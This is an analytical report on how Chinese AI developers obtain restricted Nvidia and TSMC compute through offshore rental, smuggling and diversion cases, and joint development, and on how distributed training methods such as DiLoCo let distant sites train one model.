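Offshore rental became a much bigger political issue in July 2026, after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on July 16 (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world, with performance approaching that of Anthropic's Claude Fable. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

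On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably Kimi K3 did real work. Outsiders couldn't inspect the model yet because Moonshot didn't plan to publish the weights until July 27. But Kimi K3 was clearly competitive on price. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $50 for Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were cheaper still, at $4.40 and $0.87.

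On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X of distilling Fable, meaning that it used Fable's outputs to train K3, and of obtaining restricted chips. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", "likely" to train its models (Stan 2026, *White House*). The GB300 is a Blackwell system that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to Chinese companies.

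The law treats acquiring servers differently from accessing chips. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers anywhere outside the United States, the seller should have had a license. If it only leased time on chips that a Thai company owned, it may have done only what INF Tech had already done openly in Jakarta. Some reports conflated the two. Chiacu, for example, wrote that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand, which would make the Thai chips part of the violation. It is unclear from Kratsios's wording whether he meant one set of chips or two.

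He did not name the party in Thailand, and his quoted words include no dates or number of chips. The word "likely" suggests that he was inferring what the chips were for. On the distillation charge, he presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to distill Fable. Some of them credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

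Moonshot did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. China's Ministry of Commerce later denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was common in both countries. According to CSET, the ministry's reply addressed distillation but not the chips.

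K3's quality doesn't show where Moonshot trained it. Chinese companies together had enough Nvidia chips at home for several runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Moonshot has not published enough about K3's training to rule out a smaller run. Moonshot's finances make leasing chips more plausible than buying them. A 10²⁶ run in 90 days would take about 14,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 200 racks. According to an analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026), a GB200 or GB300 rack costs $4 million to $6 million, so the hardware would cost about $0.8–1.2 billion. Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May and had annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million, so buying the racks would have taken around half of its new money.

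The same analyst said that even running K3 well requires GB200 or GB300 systems. If so, a Chinese company that wants to serve the model to many users has a reason to rent Blackwells after training ends. Access to such chips would therefore not by itself show that the company had trained on them.

### The review that followed

BIS began looking into the matter within days, and a spokesperson told The Information that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were accessing advanced US chips. An administration official described talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary. Thairath Online reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was considering a blacklisting, and possibly sanctions if it confirmed intellectual property violations.

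According to Stanciuc's summary of an August Bloomberg report, BIS enforcement staff were compiling two lists of countries as part of a broader review. One covered countries whose black markets supply restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China, a normal subject for export enforcement. The other covered countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely, which was unusual because remote use was not then illegal. It was unclear whether BIS, whose powers developed around physical goods, could police cloud contracts.

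The administration had not settled on a position. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg, and Commerce had earlier shelved draft rules that would have curbed chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it. Stanciuc concludes that K3 showed Chinese firms could reach Blackwell chips by completely legal means. The INF Tech and Tencent deals are better evidence of legal access, since the public record doesn't establish which chips Moonshot used for K3 or on what terms.

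### Limits on the method

Chinese law restricts what data a company can send to chips it rents abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so they have to customize models for local clients in China. For example, a Shanghai bank that wants a model trained on its customers' records needs a supplier with chips in China. The restriction matters less for the first stage of training a general-purpose model, which relies heavily on public text. It could matter more later, when developers want to use the conversations of hundreds of millions of Chinese users to improve the model. A company that trains abroad therefore still needs a substantial number of chips in China.

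Distance is a weaker constraint, despite ChinaTalk's doubts about latency, because only the customer's code, data and weights have to travel far. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in about 13 hours. K3's weights, at one byte each, could come back in under 40 minutes. Large video collections take much longer to send, so it might be worth flying them over on hard drives. Alibaba and ByteDance also kept increasing their training abroad, according to the Financial Times report, and would hardly have done so if distance had made it impractical.

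The more serious weakness of renting is that the customer depends on the data center's operator, which needs US chips to stay in business. A Chinese company that bought H800s in 2023 can keep using them whatever Washington decides, but one that rents could lose access if the US puts pressure on the operator. Under the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Even a Malaysian operator with a seven-year contract would risk losing access to Nvidia's next chip if it kept serving such a customer without a license.

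Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so a company that loses its lease could resume elsewhere if it has downloaded those copies regularly. It would first have to find several thousand equivalent chips while its competitors were looking for them too. Data center operators would also suffer, since about 32–63% of capacity in Southeast Asia has links to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). Even the low end of that range would be hard for the region's operators to replace, so many will probably apply for licenses before they cancel contracts.

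Renting also exposes a developer to surveillance. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the US. A Chinese laboratory that trained on an American company's machines would have to assume that US agencies might learn about its methods and perhaps obtain the weights. Tan thinks this is the most likely reason why Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries. But a foreign location may not help much if the operator is American. ByteDance's cluster in Johor is part of an arrangement with Oracle, which US authorities can reach far more easily than Indosat.

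### Renting inside the United States

A Chinese company could also rent chips in Virginia or Texas. In May 2026 Tan described this as perfectly legal, and BIS had even less power over it than over rentals abroad. When Nvidia sells chips to a US company for use in the United States, the sale is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The headquarters rule doesn't cover these sales either, because it applies only to chips sent outside the United States.

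Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent chips in the United States but says there is much less information about it. One reason is that the chips never cross a border. Reporters can trace a shipment to Jakarta through sellers, customs offices and a foreign buyer, as the Journal did for INF Tech, but a chip in Virginia leaves no such trail. The cloud company that owns it also has no duty to publish its customers' names.

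If Chinese laboratories are as worried about US intelligence as Tan believes, they may keep their most valuable training runs out of the United States and use chips there for less sensitive work, such as serving American customers. They might accept more exposure to US intelligence if they lost their leases in Southeast Asia. BIS said its November rule targeted remote arrangements "involving data centers in third countries". Six months earlier, Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

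## How do foreign intermediaries and manufacturers get chips to embargoed buyers?

A Chinese company that wants to own restricted chips instead of renting them needs someone abroad to buy or make them. In most known cases, an importer or reseller in a third country bought finished Nvidia servers and passed them on to China, a practice export officials call diversion. Huawei instead obtained millions of processor parts that other companies had ordered from TSMC.

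### The Supermicro prosecution

The best-documented diversion case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a US company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim that it was the final user. That company allegedly had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

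Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s. At the same price, $510 million would buy the equivalent of about 29,000, nearly enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days.

The case also shows how sellers' checks can fail. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had left for China, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for Supermicro's auditors to count, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

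In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the diversion happened, but it doesn't establish what Liaw did or how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

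Prosecutors have described similar schemes elsewhere. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that a trading firm allegedly ordered 130 of the servers and declared that it would install them in Taiwan. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold 1,040 chips. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges a smaller plan to send chips through Thailand. In all of these cases, the stated destination was a place where the sale would have been much easier to justify than in China.

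### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is much more disputed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Thairath Online.

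Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in Megaspeed's imports, but Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. Singapore's authorities suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went on to other destinations, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026).

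Megaspeed's ownership is disputed too. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces the company to the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was then a Megaspeed director. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and her shares had gone to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, James Tan. But when Singapore's government investigated in 2025, it identified her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton's office says Tan lives in Shanghai. C4ADS says only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

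Under the headquarters rule, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a license if its ultimate parent were Chinese, even for chips that never left Malaysia. If the company is really Singaporean and its chips are still in its own racks, it could lawfully have rented them to Chinese customers before November 2026, as Indosat did in Jakarta.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illicit transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia says the diversion claims were investigated and "debunked". But the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in November 2026 that a criminal investigation was under way (The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026). Singapore is also still investigating,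 although its authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime.

Nvidia's account of its dealings with Megaspeed has gaps. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Nvidia had also undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners by 50,000 in a figure it gave US officials. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there.

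Part of the gap could therefore come from Nvidia's poor records rather than smuggling. If its inspectors didn't know about 50,000 chips, they may not have looked for them. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Epoch AI says that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips could have reached China, which seems right given the public evidence.

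Intermediaries get chips to embargoed buyers mainly by hiding who will use them. A shell company in a country that faces fewer restrictions orders servers, declares a false end user, and re-exports the hardware. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. Officials said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

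### What small counts can show

C4ADS looked for restricted chips in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

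The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments held around 450 chips, so the two findings together cover about 500. That is about a thousandth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

The small numbers are not evidence that smuggling is rare. The university figure covers about six months and includes only chips that the records mention by name, and private AI companies, unlike public institutions, don't publish their purchases. We can't estimate a national total from the 56 chips because nobody knows what share of purchases the records capture. The findings are more useful for showing who buys. They indicate that institutions close to China's military can get restricted chips, and that some leave a record of it. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chipmakers verify who receives their products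 and that BIS work with Southeast Asian governments to disrupt the trade.

Governments can also lose track of exported servers. In a 2025 fraud case over servers shipped from Singapore to Malaysia, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters he did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025).

### Estimating the total

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 combines two calculations. One starts from the roughly 282,000 H100e that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or missing, of which Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000. Epoch then discounts for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

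A simplified version shows what drives the answer. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the others reached China. Epoch's median guesses are that 80% of what is reported is accurate and that 25% of smuggling comes to light. The total is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times (106{,}000 + 55{,}000 + 30{,}000)}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000.$$

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. Lowering only the detection rate in the simplified version from 80% to 10% raises the total from about 190,000 to 1.5 million, which spans almost all of Epoch's range. But the rate is mostly a guess. Epoch based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it's unclear whether investigators find hidden chips as often as hidden income.

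The second calculation starts from the black market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
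| Epoch AI, from the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

These estimates agree more closely than one might expect, but they share some evidence. Epoch took much of its resale method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024. In an early version of that work, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable because anyone can post a listing.

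Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at Supermicro's prices, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through Malaysia alone. That figure is probably too high, because two countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, especially when goods pass through a third port. Still, the gap makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe. A total of several hundred thousand H100e seems likely, though the evidence doesn't distinguish well between 300,000 and a million.

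### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and later extended the restrictions to chips that foreign plants made for it with US technology. Huawei therefore could not simply order advanced chips from TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). But in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by TSMC inside.

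The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei directly or indirectly.

US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's shell companies, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts the figure above 2.9 million. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C.

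A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so both years' output needed roughly 2 million. Ignoring defective dies, TSMC's could have supplied nearly all of it, though Huawei also used dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC. Much of the computing power that analysts count as Chinese-designed therefore depended on a foreign factory. The TSMC dies may have given China about as much computing power, measured in H100e, as all the smuggled Nvidia chips, though Chinese developers find Ascend chips harder to train on.

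The evidence of deception is weaker for the Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that this memory was an older type. Chinese companies other than Huawei could generally buy such memory without a license until December 2024, so its presence doesn't show that anyone misled the Korean manufacturers.

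In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (via the South China Morning Post). The following month, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls and that companies using them could face enforcement action. This makes it risky for foreign partners to host Ascend chips for Chinese developers.

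### Checks at the foundry

The Sophgo orders exposed a basic weakness in the controls. A foundry sees a design and the customer's description of it, but may not know which product the die will go into. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* reports that TSMC admits it can't rule out its chips reaching forbidden users.

In January 2025 BIS began requiring foundries to presume that any processor made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology, or anything finer, was a restricted AI chip. Foundries could overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouched for the chip, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). Because BIS counts the transistors in the finished package, a customer can't stay below the limit by ordering small dies and having them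 joined later.

BIS tightened the checks in November 2026. Foundries may no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they worked to show that their chips complied. The rule also affects chips for phones, televisions and cars, which use the same manufacturing technologies. It should make another order the size of Sophgo's much harder to place, but it does not affect the dies that Huawei already has.

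### Owning compared with renting

The owner of a smuggled chip keeps it no matter how much the United States pressures foreign data centers. The owner can also train models in private and use Chinese customers' personal data without sending it abroad.

Smuggling chips isn't obviously cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Indosat paid $43,000 for each Blackwell, so at that markup a smuggled one would cost $65,000–86,000. Tencent's rental deal comes to $80,000 per chip, including running costs.

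Maintenance is another problem. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and Nvidia says it services only authorized products, so a company with diverted chips has to find spare parts and repairs elsewhere. By contrast, the Commerce Department has let Nvidia send replacement parts to Megaspeed even though Nvidia no longer sells it chips. There is little public evidence about how often smuggled chips fail or how long repairs take, so it's hard to tell how much maintenance problems reduce their value.

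Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small lots. Sellers told reporters in 2024 of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000. At 300 chips an order, a developer would need more than 100 orders to assemble the 32,000 H100s for a 10²⁶ run. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch estimates would in theory be enough for 20 such runs at once, but probably far fewer in practice. Larger clusters may be coming. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centers, though that averages only about 3,200 chips a site. The alleged Supermicro scheme moved far more chips in a few weeks, so a well-funded buyer with the right supplier might not be limited to small lots.

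Intermediaries bear most of the criminal risk. The US conspiracy charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years in prison, and Taiwan plans five-year terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. A buyer in China is largely out of reach of both governments and mostly risks losing a deposit or a shipment. Before November 2026, a company that could rent chips openly in Malaysia had little reason to take even that risk for an ordinary training run. Stricter rental rules make smuggled chips more attractive to these companies.

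## Can partners in several countries develop one model together?

Partners in different countries can train one model together, and the methods for splitting the work between distant sites have improved quickly. But the largest run of this kind described below, Covenant-72B, used only about 1/200 of the computing needed to train a frontier model. To train a frontier model this way, a Chinese developer would need a partner with tens of thousands of modern chips, and the governments best placed to supply those chips need US permission to buy more.

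### How partners would divide the work

In joint development, one partner provides researchers, training methods and data, the other provides chips that it bought lawfully, and both keep the model's weights. In commercial rental, the owner of the chips gets money and the customer takes the model. Joint development would suit a state-backed company that has plenty of chips but too few people who know how to use them, and a Beijing laboratory that has the people but too few chips.

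The weights matter more than the hardware. Chips are heavy, need constant power and repairs, and stay under the control of whoever owns the building. Because weights are files, a partner could send even a model as large as Kimi K3 abroad within hours, giving the recipient the product of the whole training run. If the United States later cut off the data center, both partners would still have the model.

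Even with a copy of the weights, the Chinese partner needs chips at home to serve the model to many users, and it needs the foreign chips again to train a successor. The foreign partner may not know how to improve its copy. Both sides therefore have reasons to keep working together after the first training run, which gives the United States more time to notice and intervene.

### Joint laboratories, hiring and relocated companies

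The known offshore deals look like rentals. Reports about INF Tech, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance don't mention the chip owners doing research on the models or keeping copies.

Jais, an Arabic and English model from 2023, is closer to joint development. The Emirati company G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi built it with the US chipmaker Cerebras and trained it on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. It had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 395 billion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/3,000 of the compute of a frontier run in 2026. Neither country was under a US arms embargo. Jais shows that the division of labor works, but none of these cases is a frontier model that an embargoed developer and a foreign partner trained together.

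Joint laboratories and co-authored papers mainly transfer methods. For example, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published the residual network in 2015, and most large language models still use its central idea. But methods also spread without partnerships. In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, the distributed training method explained below. Within about a year, the start-up Prime Intellect had used it to train a 10-billion-parameter model. A joint laboratory can also transfer unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed.

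Hiring also transfers that kind of knowledge. In 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, to help lead its work on AI models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. An office in Singapore or California can employ people who don't want to move to China. It's hard to measure how much this recruiting adds, because companies don't publish what new hires teach them. It also doesn't ease the chip shortage, since the headquarters rule applies to a Chinese company's foreign offices too.

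A company could instead move its headquarters out of China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025, but it built its product largely on other companies' models, so its case is weak evidence about frontier training. In principle, a company falls outside the headquarters rule if both it and its ultimate parent are really based elsewhere. The November 2026 rule makes this route less reliable. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to check whether persons in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control a company. A company that has cut enough ties to pass these checks can probably buy chips, but China then has less claim on what it develops.

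### Which governments have the chips, and on what terms?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most generous terms. Since July 10, 2026, some buyers there have been able to get advanced chips without a license. BIS set out the conditions in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It kept the license requirement for the country as a whole and exempted three groups:

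- Government agencies, including the armed forces, are exempt. State-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees are not, so a university laboratory that runs on government grants would apparently still need a license.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt until April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status.
- Eight US companies are exempt along with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

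The exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. It also doesn't override separate license requirements for dangerous uses and users. MGX, an Emirati company outside the exemption, still needs licenses, though BIS says it intends to review applications involving MGX favorably.

These terms strictly limit who receives the hardware, but the Federal Register notice doesn't cover who may keep weights trained on it. If Chinese researchers contributed code and data to a G42 model, any bar on giving them a copy would have to come from another source, such as G42's other agreements or the November rule on remote access. G42 would have a lot to lose by giving them one, since its exemption expires within months and BIS can end it sooner. The terms also depend on wider politics. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips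 and military equipment*, notes that the UAE plays a growing role in US strategy toward Iran.

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips could complete two 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once in 90 days. In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, of which 50 will serve an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the other 34 megawatts could power about 17,000 Blackwells, enough for one frontier run if Humain used them for nothing else.

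Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johnson reports that the November rule requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licenses.

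The Malaysian government has agreed to only part of this. It told data center operators to comply and planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from other countries (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His position doesn't exempt anyone, because US law covers the chips no matter who invests in the data center, but it suggests that Malaysia won't enforce the rule against Chinese-backed projects on Washington's behalf.

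A government that doesn't know who owns the chips in its data centers is unlikely to know who shares the models trained there. Malaysia may be in this position. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, and Malaysia has asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

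### How distant sites can train one model

So far the partners' chips have all been in one place. Partners could also combine clusters in several countries, and even link foreign clusters to chips inside China. This is difficult because chips have to exchange results constantly during training.

In ordinary training, groups of chips process different batches of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust the model's weights to reduce its errors. The groups then average their gradients and update the weights before starting the next step. Exchanging gradients takes a fraction of a second inside a data center, but over the internet it would take so long that the chips would sit idle nearly all the time.

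Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the number of exchanges. The method works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, often several hundred, on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others.
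4. A second optimizer averages the differences and applies the result to the starting weights. It has momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. All sites then begin the next round from the merged weights.

Without momentum, the merging step for R sites is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_r\right),$$

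where θ_r stands for the weights at site r after its solo training and α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new weights are simply the average of the sites' weights. This works because sites that start from the same point and train on similar data tend to move in similar directions. If they train alone for too long, they drift apart and the average gets worse.

In Douillard and colleagues' test with eight sites, the result was as good as that of ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

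### How much data would cross the border?

Consider a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that its training took about 235,000 steps. If a site sends and receives one 32-bit number for every parameter, each exchange moves

$$2 \times (671 \times 10^{9}) \times 32 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits},$$

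or 5.4 terabytes. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Two data centers could easily have a link of 10 gigabits a second, but even then the exchanges would take 32 years.

| Method | Data per exchange | Number of exchanges | Total time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 5.4 terabytes | 235,000 | 32 years |
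| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 5.4 terabytes | 470 | 23 days |
| SparseLoCo, every 30 steps | 37 gigabytes | 7,800 | 3 days |

SparseLoCo is a newer variant that also compresses the updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32. This shrank the data by a factor of (4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14), or about 146. Each site stored what it had left out and added most of it to later updates, so the method lost less information than the compression suggests.

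Developers can also hide much of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they train the rest. Two or three large partners with good connections would therefore have little trouble with bandwidth.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute, because distant sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks and send only those back to the cluster that updates the weights. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 scattered nodes, according to Epoch AI, and generating them used four times as much compute as training. Generating attempts depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and the H20s already in China do this kind of work well.

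### The largest distributed runs

The table compares four training runs over the internet with a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 dates from 2024, Consilience from 2025 and the other two from 2026. FLOP figures use the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Participants | Reported loss | Frontier run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
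| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes, 112 H100s | 18% of time spent on exchanges | 1,700 times |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Invited participants | – | 350 times |
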